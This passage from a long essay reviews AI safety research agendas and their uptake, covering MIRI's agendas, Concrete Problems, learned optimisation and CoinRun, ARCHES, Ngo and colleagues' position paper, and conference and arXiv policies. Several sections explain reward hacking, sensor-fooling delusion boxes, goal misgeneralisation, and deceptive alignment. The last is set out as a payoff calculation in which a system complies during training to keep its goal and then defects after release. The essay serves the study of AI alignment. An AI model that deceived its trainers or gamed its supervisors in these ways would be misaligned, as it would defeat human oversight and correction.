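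A poorly supported ranking could also do damage by drawing students and money towards whatever a few prominent people favour. The ratings in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, for example, came without a formal method. An unranked list at least lets researchers choose problems that suit their skills. This defence of unranked lists is stronger for a paper about one method than for one with more than 200 questions. Almost any later project on language models will resemble one of those questions, so it is very hard to tell whether anyone chose their work because of the agenda.

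## Agendas that machine learning took up late or little

*Concrete Problems*, *Unsolved Problems* and the RLHF agenda are famous because people used them, so judging by those three alone would overstate how dependably a list of open problems recruits researchers. Other agendas without experiments, published between 2014 and 2020, had much less effect on machine learning or affected it only years later. Three of the four described here appear on the publication list of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit.

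### Theory before testing

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, spent years publicising the dangers of machines far more capable than people before turning to technical research in 2013. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's research programme. The paper's central claim is that good test results are not enough reason to trust a machine smarter than its designers, and that researchers also need a mathematical account of what it means for such a machine to reason and decide well.

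Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a capable system may find strategies in the real world that no test environment contains. Their first piece of evidence is the evolved circuit, also cited in *Concrete Problems*, that became a makeshift radio. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that radio.

Soares and Fallenstein compare the theory they want with the theory of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but his description showed what a practical program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description for intelligence in general.

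One missing part is a theory of good decisions. Suppose a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and each player can cooperate or defect. Each gets £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the other gets nothing. A standard way to choose is to hold the opponent's move fixed and compare one's own options. Defecting then earns £1 or £2 more, so both copies defect and get £1 each. But the copies run the same code and always make the same move, so they can only get £3 each or £1 each, and cooperating is better. Soares and Fallenstein ask for a general rule that handles such cases, including those in which the opponent makes the same move only 98% of the time.

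MIRI deliberately chose topics for its agenda that few people studied. It left out program verification, which it considered crucial, because a lively community already worked on it. This was a sensible use of a small institute's time, but it meant that few researchers already had a reason to read the agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a post announcing its next agenda, explained that MIRI had started with the least understood problems, while *Concrete Problems* had started with those easiest to connect to existing research.

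MIRI released the agenda as a technical report, and Springer reprinted it in a 2017 book about the technological singularity. The best-known follow-up, also from MIRI, deals with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to statements that a reasoner could in principle prove or disprove but has not had time to work out.

### A review by the competition

Few agendas have had their results examined as closely as MIRI's. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and asked it for its best recent work. MIRI sent five papers and results, four of them on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Its own reviewers were Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, who wrote *Concrete Problems* with two coauthors.

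The reviewers found most of MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One paper, on software that checks proofs, was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisors agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a two-year grant of about $1.5 million a year.

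Four reviewers had a stake in an agenda of their own, but the outside academics were no more impressed, and Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisors. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If that is right, the reviewers' verdict is weak evidence about the research, and MIRI had little prospect of persuading outsiders through papers alone.

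MIRI also disagreed with the underlying judgement about deep learning. In *MIRI update and fundraising case*, it said it was relatively pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without methods more principled than then-current machine learning. Progress since then has come mostly from deep learning, which makes the advisors' doubts about the usefulness of MIRI's theory look reasonable. But this progress does not refute MIRI's pessimism, because MIRI feared powerful systems that nobody understands.

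Lack of money is a poor explanation for the agenda's small audience. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. MIRI has since moved away from such research, and the 2024 and 2025 papers on its publication list are about regulation, international agreements and ways to halt dangerous AI development.

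### Two agendas from the summer of 2016

MIRI's second agenda is a better comparison for *Concrete Problems*. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed eight research areas and hoped to highlight topics in machine learning "that appear tractable today". MIRI announced the report on 27 July, five weeks after *Concrete Problems* appeared on arXiv, and planned to devote about half its research time to the new agenda.

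The two groups had exchanged ideas. Taylor and colleagues thank Christiano, and to a lesser extent Amodei and Olah, for the initial ideas behind many of their topics. Four of their eight topics roughly match problems in the other paper.

| *Concrete Problems* | Taylor and colleagues | First experiment in *Concrete Problems* | Next step in Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Impact measures | A toy room full of vases | Use a theory of causation to separate intended from unintended effects |
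| Reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals | Worlds with a delusion box | Find a representation of the world that a delusion box cannot fool |
| Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | Balancing a pole with the reward shown in 10% of episodes | Work out what a system should report about its own actions |
| Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification | A speech recogniser that knows when it is uncertain | Extend a theory of learners that ask for help to neural networks |

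The delusion box shows how differently they treated the same idea. *Concrete Problems* proposed building worlds that contain one and testing agents in them. Taylor and colleagues instead work through a thought experiment about a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. They assume that the system has a detailed internal model of the world and that its designers can identify one state, G, in which the room definitely contains a sandwich. A function φ reduces each state S to a few important features, and the system prefers states whose features are close to those of G:

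U(S) = −(distance between φ(S) and φ(G)).

The result depends on the choice of φ. The system could fake a sandwich by putting a photograph of one in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. The sensors would give the same readings as for a real sandwich, but moving the camera would reveal the photograph. If φ keeps the features that help predict future observations, the fake should therefore be far from G.

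A delusion box defeats this defence, because a system inside a convincing virtual reality will never observe anything that gives the illusion away. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the system enters the box, it could still look round and find no sandwich, so that state is far from G. If φ changes slowly, the state just after it enters must also be far from G. They present this as an idea worth formalising and testing but offer no task or score, so a reader would have to solve much of the problem before running an experiment.

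They also want guarantees that ordinary experiments can hardly provide, such as that "the system makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. To show why, they retell a parable about an army that trained a network to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learned to judge brightness, because the photographs showed every Soviet tank in sunshine and every American tank under cloud.

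"Knows What It Knows" learning methods keep every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and answer only when all of them agree. The hypothesis about tanks and the hypothesis about brightness disagree on a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner asks a person. The known efficient versions handle only simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be right. Taylor and colleagues want to relax both limits. They reject another method whose answers would include the truth about 95% of the time, because a single error could do too much harm. A conference might well publish a method that raised a score from 90% to 95%, but that method would not solve the problem by their standard.

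They do propose one test of the usual kind, under the topic of mild optimization, which is about systems that stop once they have done a job well enough. A researcher could build Atari-style games with deliberate glitches and look for agents that score well without exploiting them.

### Why one spread and the other did not

MIRI (2017) published a general introduction to the agenda based on a talk that Taylor had given at a conference for effective altruists. She had also presented it at a colloquium organised by MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Both audiences already cared about AI risk. The report, *Alignment for advanced machine learning systems* (Taylor, 2020), appeared in a book only in 2020, when Taylor and her co-authors contributed it to a collection on the ethics of AI that also included essays on mass unemployment and autonomous weapons.

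MIRI itself soon reconsidered its plans. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its staff wrote that they expected AGI sooner than they had a year before. No later paper on MIRI's publication list names any of the eight topics in its title, although one from 2017 deals with the closely related question of whether an AI system that is uncertain about its goals will let people correct it. Researchers elsewhere took up some of the topics under other names, as they did with side effects in the gridworlds and SafeLife.

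Neither paper reports experiments, so the lack of them cannot explain why only one spread. The papers also differed in many other ways. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and leading universities wrote *Concrete Problems* and posted it on arXiv, and three organisations promoted it, while MIRI published its own report. *Concrete Problems* also came first, described present-day systems and proposed experiments that a student could start at once. Two papers are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

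MIRI's reputation probably hurt the uptake of its agenda. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream researchers dismissive of AI safety, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. This was the funder's impression, not a survey finding, and Open Philanthropy was close to the researchers who wrote the rival paper.

Jan Leike's case suggests that the content mattered too. Leike, who led the gridworlds project, had no obvious reason to avoid MIRI. Taylor and colleagues thank him for conversations, and he had written a theoretical paper with Taylor and Fallenstein that same year. Yet his group took its side-effects test from *Concrete Problems*. Even a ready-made experiment did not guarantee uptake. Nobody seems to have taken up the glitchy Atari games, or the speech recogniser in *Concrete Problems*.

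Although machine learning as a whole was harder to reach, safety researchers knew all three agendas. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for learning rewards from users' feedback, lists both MIRI agendas and *Concrete Problems* among the work it builds on.

### Learned optimisation and the coin

MIRI's publication list also includes *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues. The paper starts by distinguishing systems that training has optimised from systems that themselves optimise. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until it performs well. The finished network may simply apply rules, as an image classifier generally does, or it could search through possible plans and choose the one that scores best on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that searches in this way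 a mesa-optimizer and the training process the base optimizer.

Suppose a company trains a network to direct delivery vans to its depots, and every depot in the training data has a red gate. The network might learn to compare routes and choose the fastest one to the depot, or the fastest one to a red gate. Both objectives produce the same behaviour in training, so the company cannot tell from the results which one the network learned. If the company later paints a depot's gate green, the two objectives will produce different behaviour.

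Hubinger and colleagues ask under what circumstances a trained network will be an optimiser. They also ask what objective such a network will have and how designers can make it match their own, a problem they call inner alignment. This differs from reward hacking because it can arise even when the reward is correct. The paper came out on arXiv and seems never to have appeared at a conference or in a journal.

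An experiment brought the second question to a major conference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, it was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

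At test time the researchers changed only the coin's position, moving it to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still moved skilfully through the level, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end. The rewards during training had been correct, but the agent could earn them by aiming for either the coin or the end of the level. The army's photographs had the same flaw, because tanks and sunshine always appeared together.

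The agent remained competent, unlike those in the lava gridworld, which failed altogether after a small change to the map. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but its goal does not. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. The larger the share of such levels, the less often the agents ignored the coin.

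Another team repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. When they spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. This is encouraging for CoinRun, where the designers know which two things they have confused, but less helpful when nobody has noticed a pattern in the training data, such as every gate being red.

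Other researchers then tried to solve the coin problem. *CoinRun* (2023) presents an algorithm that continues to learn in levels with moved coins, without seeing any reward there, and compares it with a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels.

None of these experiments shows that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. A network that had simply learned to move right and jump over monsters would behave in much the same way. Langosco and colleagues could measure which goal the agent's behaviour served without knowing whether it searched through plans internally. The part of the 2019 agenda that entered the conference therefore did not depend on mesa-optimization, the agenda's central concept.

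ICML published the experiment in 2022. This sequence is consistent with the view that the idea needed a result to be accepted at a conference, but does not prove it. A theorem might also have been enough. There is no sign that Hubinger and colleagues submitted their paper to a conference, so nobody knows how reviewers would have received it. The RLHF agenda later made the general point in a journal without a new experiment, listing a policy that learns the wrong goal from correct rewards among RLHF's fundamental limitations. By then there were experiments to cite.

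The agenda probably contributed the question of whether an agent that scores low on a new level is clumsy or is competently doing something else. The score alone does not distinguish the two, and researchers had to suspect the second before they would look for it. Moving a coin takes little effort, and CoinRun's creators had already built the game to measure how well agents generalise.

### An agenda about extinction

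In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, then at Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the Université de Montréal, were open about their motive. They asked how AI development might threaten humanity's survival over the next century, and which research could reduce the danger. Critch had also worked on MIRI's 2016 agenda.

The main concept in "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" is prepotence. Roughly, an AI technology is prepotent if its use would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. A network of automated mines and factories that kept expanding and that nobody could shut down would be prepotent, whether or not any single machine in it was more intelligent than a person. The definition does not mention neural networks or rewards, so it can still apply if the technology changes.

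Critch and Krueger then examine 29 existing research directions for their likely effect on existential safety. They warn that progress in any of them could do harm if people deploy it carelessly, and they call their assessment method "highly rudimentary". The paper is more useful for choosing a field than for finding an experiment to run soon within one.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, appeared on arXiv in June 2020 and seems to have had no journal or conference version. There is little sign that it started a line of experiments in machine learning. A year later, Hendrycks and his co-authors left extinction out of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" because they thought the subject would put machine learning researchers off. The uptake of the two papers is consistent with that judgement, but the papers also differ in scope and in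 how closely they follow existing benchmarks. Krueger also worked on the CoinRun experiment and, later, on Anwar's 2024 agenda.

### Publishing apart from machine learning

None of these four agendas seems to have gone through peer review at a machine learning venue when it first appeared. Critics see this as part of a wider habit. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that safety researchers have built a separate system with its own funders, training programmes and online forums, where ideas do not get enough scrutiny from people with other assumptions. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the criticism comes from within the network it describes.

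The article gives two examples of the harm. Language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and "reinvent" its methods. Other critics examined claims that AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals. They pointed out that a small, overlapping group of researchers had written most of the papers making these claims, and compared the field to research on ape language 50 years ago, when researchers saw what they hoped to see.

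An agenda that circulates mainly among sympathetic readers is less likely to be criticized by outsiders. The closest examination of MIRI's work came from a funder whose advisors had written a competing agenda, because hardly anyone else had the background to judge it. *Concrete Problems* also did not go through formal review, but it reached enough outsiders to draw criticism from Raji and Dobbe.

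Defenders reply that conferences had no place for this kind of work, and MIRI's publication list partly supports this. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted two of the listed papers in 2016, both with mathematical results, and NeurIPS accepted another in 2018. Workshops took several shorter papers, including one on how to keep an AI system open to correction. The agendas themselves came out as technical reports, preprints and book chapters. People in MIRI's circle could evidently pass peer review when they had a theorem, which suggests that the form of an agenda was an obstacle.

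At least one reviewed outlet existed, so the reply goes too far if it means that there were none. In 2015, *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the main American AI society, published a broad list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Researchers themselves also usually gave other explanations. According to Transformer, Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons for avoiding machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. This is one person's summary of conversations, but it describes people who had mostly not tried to publish in those venues.

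Other defences concern the quality and speed of review. Overworked reviewers increasingly leave reviewing to chatbots, a practice that ICML has condemned. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". That delay is a serious problem for someone testing the latest model, whose results may be out of date by the time they appear, but it matters much less for an agenda. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about problems they expected to remain open for years, and review did not delay readers' access to the RLHF agenda, because they already had the preprint.

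## Position papers at the main conferences

There is little sign that the earlier agendas were ever submitted to a leading conference. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, has no main experiment. It was rejected by ICML in 2023 and published at ICLR in 2024. By then ICML had opened a separate track for position papers, and NeurIPS opened one in 2025.

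### An argument about machines that did not yet exist

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* began in 2022 as a forum report for readers who already knew machine learning. In the conference version, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that an AGI trained like the chatbots of 2023 could learn to work against its developers. They call it a position paper. Its main contribution is the argument, although it also reviews research directions.

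The argument starts from reward hacking, which can arise because RLHF rewards whatever looks good to human judges. In one early experiment, a robot claw trained to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the judges. Ngo and colleagues expect such tricks to become harder to catch as AI systems gain situational awareness, the ability to use facts about themselves and their circumstances when choosing what to do. A system that knew what its supervisors could check might cheat only where they couldn't. If the supervisors punished the cheating they found, they could teach the system to cheat more subtly.

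The next step concerns goals. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun test, also rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which needed its own key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers reversed this, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. Ngo and colleagues think that a more capable system would learn goals that apply in many more situations, over longer periods and on a larger scale. Their evidence for this is weaker. They point out that people who evolved to seek the approval of their neighbours now seek it from millions. They also note that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English, followed them in French too, though this is very different from pursuing a plan for years.

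The last step in the argument is that a system with such a goal would have a reason to hide it. Suppose a system chooses between two actions in every round. Its developers reward action A, but its own goal favours action B, which is worth 1 to it each time. If it takes B during training, training changes its goal after, say, five rounds, so it gets 5 in total. If it takes A for all 100 rounds of training, its goal survives, and it can take B in 1,000 rounds after release, for a total of 1,000. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires a goal that extends beyond training, an understanding of how training works, and some way to tell when training has ended.

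Nobody could test the whole argument in 2023, because it concerns systems far more capable than any that existed then. Ngo and colleagues give three reasons for making it anyway: researchers cannot verify what a neural network has learned, new abilities can appear with little warning, and progress is fast. These are good reasons to start thinking early, but they would apply to almost any feared ability, so they do not make this one more likely.

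### One rejection and one acceptance

The best available account of ICML's decision is a hostile post on SneerClub, a forum that mocks people who worry about AI catastrophe. The post, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, quotes Ngo's complaint on Twitter. According to the post, ICML told Ngo and his co-authors that it allowed position papers, but that the paper's key concerns were too "speculative" and that it was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The reviewers had apparently liked the paper, but a chair overruled them.

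The objection echoes the wording of ICML's criteria, which the same post quotes. ICML said it would judge results on how far they were objectively established "and/or" on their potential for scientific and technological impact. Taken literally, the "and/or" would allow a paper to be accepted on potential impact alone. But reviewers would have had to guess at the impact of a paper about hypothetical systems, and the chair seems to have wanted firmer grounds for acceptance.

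The ICLR version contains two small tests of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. For the first, Ngo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from the AI company Anthropic about the nature of a language model. The questions included whether human feedback changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and whether Frank Sinatra or Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, was more relevant to the model's development. GPT-4 answered 85% correctly, whereas guessing between two options would give about 50%. Anthropic's tests of earlier models had been inconclusive.

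In the second test, GPT-4 read ten CNN articles from 2020 and 2023 and judged whether each could have been in its training data, which ended in September 2021. It got all ten right. The probability of doing so by guessing is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. When all information about dates was removed, as in an ablation, GPT-4 made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers, but got the other six right by reasoning about events in the articles.

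Both tests support only the claim about situational awareness, and that support is limited because a model can identify Sinatra as a singer without having any information about itself. Ngo and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI may have given GPT-4 the cut-off date in instructions that users cannot see. Neither test measures whether a model has a misaligned goal, seeks power or behaves differently after its release.

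The tests used the GPT-4 version of 14 March 2023, and ICML's deadline usually falls around the end of January, so the original ICML submission cannot have included them. The self-knowledge test was already in Ngo and colleagues' preprint of 1 September 2023, a few weeks before ICLR's usual deadline, so ICLR's reviewers did not need to ask for it. ICML's rejection or the release of a much better model may have prompted the tests.

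The conference version was also more modest. It includes a note that the paper mainly offers "conceptual analysis of existing findings", as was typical for position papers at ICLR. Ngo and colleagues moved the research directions, which had their own section in the September preprint, to an appendix, possibly because of ICLR's page limit. They also cut the abstract's warning that misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world". They later restored the warning to the abstract of the preprint, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, and added more direct experimental evidence published up to early 2025.

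ICLR accepted a mainly conceptual paper through its ordinary process. The changes may have helped, or the second set of reviewers may have been more sympathetic. In the accepted version, the part closest to a research agenda comes after the references.

### ICML opens a track

ICML invited position papers as a separate category for its 2024 meeting because many important contributions did not "fit the typical mold of a traditional conference research paper". The main track continued to emphasise original research and novel results. Reviewers in the new track judged whether a paper presented a compelling perspective that the field should hear more about, and ICML told them they did not have to agree with it.

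Much of the procedure was the same in both tracks. Papers had the same deadline and eight-page limit, and reviewers did not know who had written them. Accepted position papers went into the conference proceedings, and ICML gave talks to the same proportion of them as of other papers. But position papers went only to reviewers who had volunteered for them, so the reviewers were more likely to accept the format.

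The track still requires papers to support their claims, but its criteria don't call for a new experiment or theorem. ICML asked for clear reasoning and, "where appropriate", evidence, which can come from other people's work, much as at TMLR. Reviewers also considered whether a paper addressed an important topic, was likely to start a constructive discussion, was well written and dealt with the relevant literature.

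ICML's first call for position papers suited AI safety agendas well, because its suggested topics included "research priorities for ML" and the concerns of the AI safety community. Neither was on the list by 2025, but ICML said that its lists were not exhaustive and still gave an argument for or against a research direction as an example of a position.

The later calls also set stricter requirements for the argument. In 2025, ICML required papers to state their position in the title and answer at least one serious opposing view in an "Alternative Views" section. For 2026, it added that a position must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and asked reviewers to check whether a paper specifies who should do what next. NeurIPS has slightly different rules.

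| | ICML 2024 | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Clearly stated | Also non-obvious and falsifiable | Short enough to summarise in under three sentences |
| Support | Reasoning, and evidence where appropriate | Reasoning, and evidence where appropriate | Reasoning, experiments or a synthesis of the literature |
| Opposing views | No required section | Required section in the main text | Optional section |
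| Next steps | Not a criterion | Plausible steps, and who should take them | Not a criterion |

Falsifiability is an awkward standard to apply to a recommendation, because no observation could show that "researchers should study reward hacking" is false. But an observation could undermine the reason for the recommendation, such as the claim that larger models exploit flawed rewards more often than small ones. To meet the standard, authors therefore have to state the factual claims their advice depends on.

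ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers, or about one for every 45. It gives a 27% acceptance rate for the main track but not the number of position papers submitted, so it does not show whether the new position paper track was easier to get into.

### The pilot at NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) announced a similar track. They wanted researchers to discuss how their methods might affect science and the wider world, including medicine, government and the military. The first NeurIPS call took much of its wording from ICML's.

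The organisers of the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track rejected 140 of the 657 submissions (21%) before review, according to *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025). Some of these papers had unclear arguments, the wrong format or titles that did not express the argument. Many others were what Engelhardt and Gorman called "semi-technical". These papers argued that the field should adopt a particular method, often the authors' own, and offered benchmark results as evidence. The organisers thought that technical reviewers should judge such claims.

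The organisers accepted 40 (about 8%) of the 496 papers that remained after withdrawals and early rejections. At the 27% rate of ICML's main track, they would have accepted about 134. NeurIPS (2025) explained that the organisers deliberately kept the number low to give each paper more attention, with new forms of presentation and advice on how to communicate its message to a wide audience. They admitted that they had rejected papers with high scores, and that they had turned down some technically excellent papers because only specialists could have discussed them.

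That policy is a poor fit for AI safety agendas. An agenda for mechanistic interpretability, for example, is useful mainly to people who know how researchers reverse-engineer neural networks, and a general audience would struggle to discuss its problems. NeurIPS published these totals without acceptance figures by subject, so they don't show whether AI safety papers did worse than others.

Authors complained about the small number of accepted papers and the narrow range of views it allowed. Many also thought the track was biased against technical topics. Others objected that they could not answer their reviewers directly. The organisers had replaced the usual replies with a survey of authors and a procedure for reporting misconduct, because research suggested that replies can bias decisions and expose reviewers to bullying. The organisers said they had read the survey responses before making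 decisions, but authors still could not discuss requested changes with their reviewers.

Reviewing also took too long. About 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, so the organisers had to find emergency replacements to get at least three reviews for each paper. Decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadline to submit a rejected paper elsewhere. The organisers apologised and concluded that future tracks should recruit more reviewers than they expect to need, give clearer guidance with examples and accept a larger share of papers.

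NeurIPS (2026) kept its position paper track for a second year and changed most of what authors had disliked. It planned to bring the track's acceptance standards and deadlines closer to those of other tracks and to draw reviewers from a shared pool. If reviewers failed in their duties, the organisers could withhold the reviews of their own papers in any track. Authors had a week from late July to early August to discuss their papers with reviewers, and the organisers scheduled decisions for 24 September.

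The organisers also changed how they judged papers. In 2025 they had chosen papers largely for their potential to start a discussion. In 2026 they put more weight on the quality of the argument and said more clearly that authors should support it with evidence. NeurIPS accepts many kinds of evidence from any discipline, but claims about machine learning systems must have a basis in technical research. The urgency of a danger does not excuse a weak argument. These criteria would still allow a paper like the one by Ngo and colleagues, which supports its claims about existing systems with citations, but its predictions about future systems could be criticised as speculative.

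The organisers also set a stricter rule on AI-written text than the main track had. Position paper authors could use AI in their research, but could use it on the text only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. In a June blog post, NeurIPS (2026) called AI-written papers an acute risk to peer review. The risk is plausibly greater for position papers, because a language model can write a fluent argument in minutes and reviewers have no experiment to check it against.

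### Turning a list into a thesis

A list of problems alone does not qualify for either conference's position track. The team with eight unsolved problems in reading road signs in bad weather would have to decide what it wants the field to do. It might argue that researchers should report accuracy in the worst weather instead of average accuracy. To satisfy ICML, it would also have to answer critics who think average accuracy matters more because fog is rare, and say who should change the benchmarks. One or two of the eight problems would support this argument, and the team would have to cut the others or move them to an appendix.

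Two papers from ICML's 2024 position paper track show how research agendas have adapted. Both address disagreement among people about how an AI system should behave, one of the many problems Casper and colleagues had listed in their RLHF agenda.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which a language model could reflect disagreement among people. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. The model could describe the range of reasonable answers, or it could answer from a viewpoint that the user chooses. Or it could match the opinions of a population, so that if 30% of the population thinks eating meat is wrong, the model would say so about 30% of the time. The paper also proposes three types of benchmark for measuring progress, and both the distinctions and the benchmarks could have appeared in an ordinary research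 agenda.

The paper uses these definitions to argue that existing alignment methods may be fundamentally limited. Other people's results and the paper's own experiments suggest that standard methods can make a model's answers less like the spread of opinion in a population. The argument gives readers a reason to care about the definitions, and a researcher could refute it by finding an existing method that preserves the spread. The title names only a topic, which ICML's 2024 rules allowed but its 2025 rules would not have.

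The other paper concerns social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences into a decision, for example by voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues drew on discussions at a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They ask who should give feedback to an AI system, what form it should take and how developers should combine conflicting answers. Their first preprint had a neutral title, *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, but the conference version is called *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). The new title makes a claim that a critic can reject, for instance by arguing that companies should choose the values of their products themselves and let customers decide which products to buy.

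Position papers have to argue for a recommendation, so they can't leave every problem unranked. This partly makes up for the lack of priorities in the agendas of Casper, Anwar and their colleagues. Position papers also have to discuss objections, which *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* did not do.

The main drawback of position papers is their narrow scope. Anwar and colleagues could not make a serious case for all of their challenges in eight pages. Readers would still get more from the long agendas when looking for a neglected problem, but more from a position paper when deciding whether one particular problem deserves attention.

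### Recognition or separation

The tracks have given conceptual work a more secure place in machine learning. ICML rejected the paper by Ngo and colleagues, apparently because a chair considered its concerns too speculative. A year later, ICML invited papers on the concerns of the AI safety community and told reviewers that they could recommend a paper without agreeing with it. There is no evidence that the rejection led to the track, but anyone submitting a similar paper would now know in advance what reviewers will look for.

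Arguably, the tracks also keep such papers apart from research. ICML contrasts position papers, which are about what should be done, with main-track papers, which "report on advances that have already been accomplished". It also requires the title of each position paper to start with the word "Position", which identifies the paper's type in an author's list of publications. NeurIPS describes its position track as "intentionally distinctive from and non-overlapping with" the others, and does not let authors switch between tracks. A main-track reviewer who dislikes a paper without experiments can now recommend the position track instead of deciding whether the argument is a contribution to research.

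The paper by Ngo and colleagues appeared at ICLR without the position-paper label, so its title looks like that of any other conference paper. The label's effect depends on how readers and hiring committees treat it, which nobody seems to have measured. Reviewing position papers separately is also practical, because the criteria for a good experiment are of little help in judging a recommendation. The troubled first year at NeurIPS suggests that reviewers need time to learn different criteria.

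For most conceptual papers, a labelled place in the proceedings is probably better than depending on a particular chair's views. Agenda papers gain less, because position tracks require a thesis and most main tracks require new results. NeurIPS also excludes literature reviews from its position track, which would be a problem for an agenda that resembles a survey, like the one on RLHF. TMLR is still the better choice for a long list of problems. But an agenda that its authors can turn into an argument can now get peer review through a position track, and peer review has become more valuable since arXiv began to require it for position papers in computer science.

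## arXiv's 2025 rule on review and position papers

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has considered review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. Casper and colleagues posted their RLHF agenda on arXiv in July 2023 and published it in a journal that December. A similar paper would now probably need to be peer reviewed and accepted before it could appear on arXiv.

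### How moderation works

arXiv began in 1991, when the physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote scripts to automate a mailing list for new papers. It left Cornell University in 2026 to become an independent non-profit. Its volunteer moderators do not review papers as a journal would. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explains that a moderator usually glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved. An established author's next paper usually passes, while new authors get a closer look. Moderators put a small share of papers on hold, for instance because they seem to be in the wrong category, fall outside arXiv's scope or make no sense.

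Until October 2025, arXiv's computer science moderators could accept review articles and position papers at their discretion. arXiv ended this practice with a notice, *Attention Authors* (2025). Authors now have to send proof that a journal or conference has accepted the paper after peer review, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it. Workshop review generally does not count, so acceptance at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop on ML safety would not have been enough. If arXiv rejects a paper, its authors can appeal for permission to resubmit it once it has passed peer review.

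arXiv blamed generative AI, which had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and considered many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that moderators did not have the resources to tell the good surveys from the bad ones. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, carried his comment.

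The complaint about annotated bibliographies hardly applies to agenda papers, which mainly discuss open research issues. But exempting them would not have solved arXiv's problem, because moderators would still have had to read each survey closely enough to decide whether it qualified.

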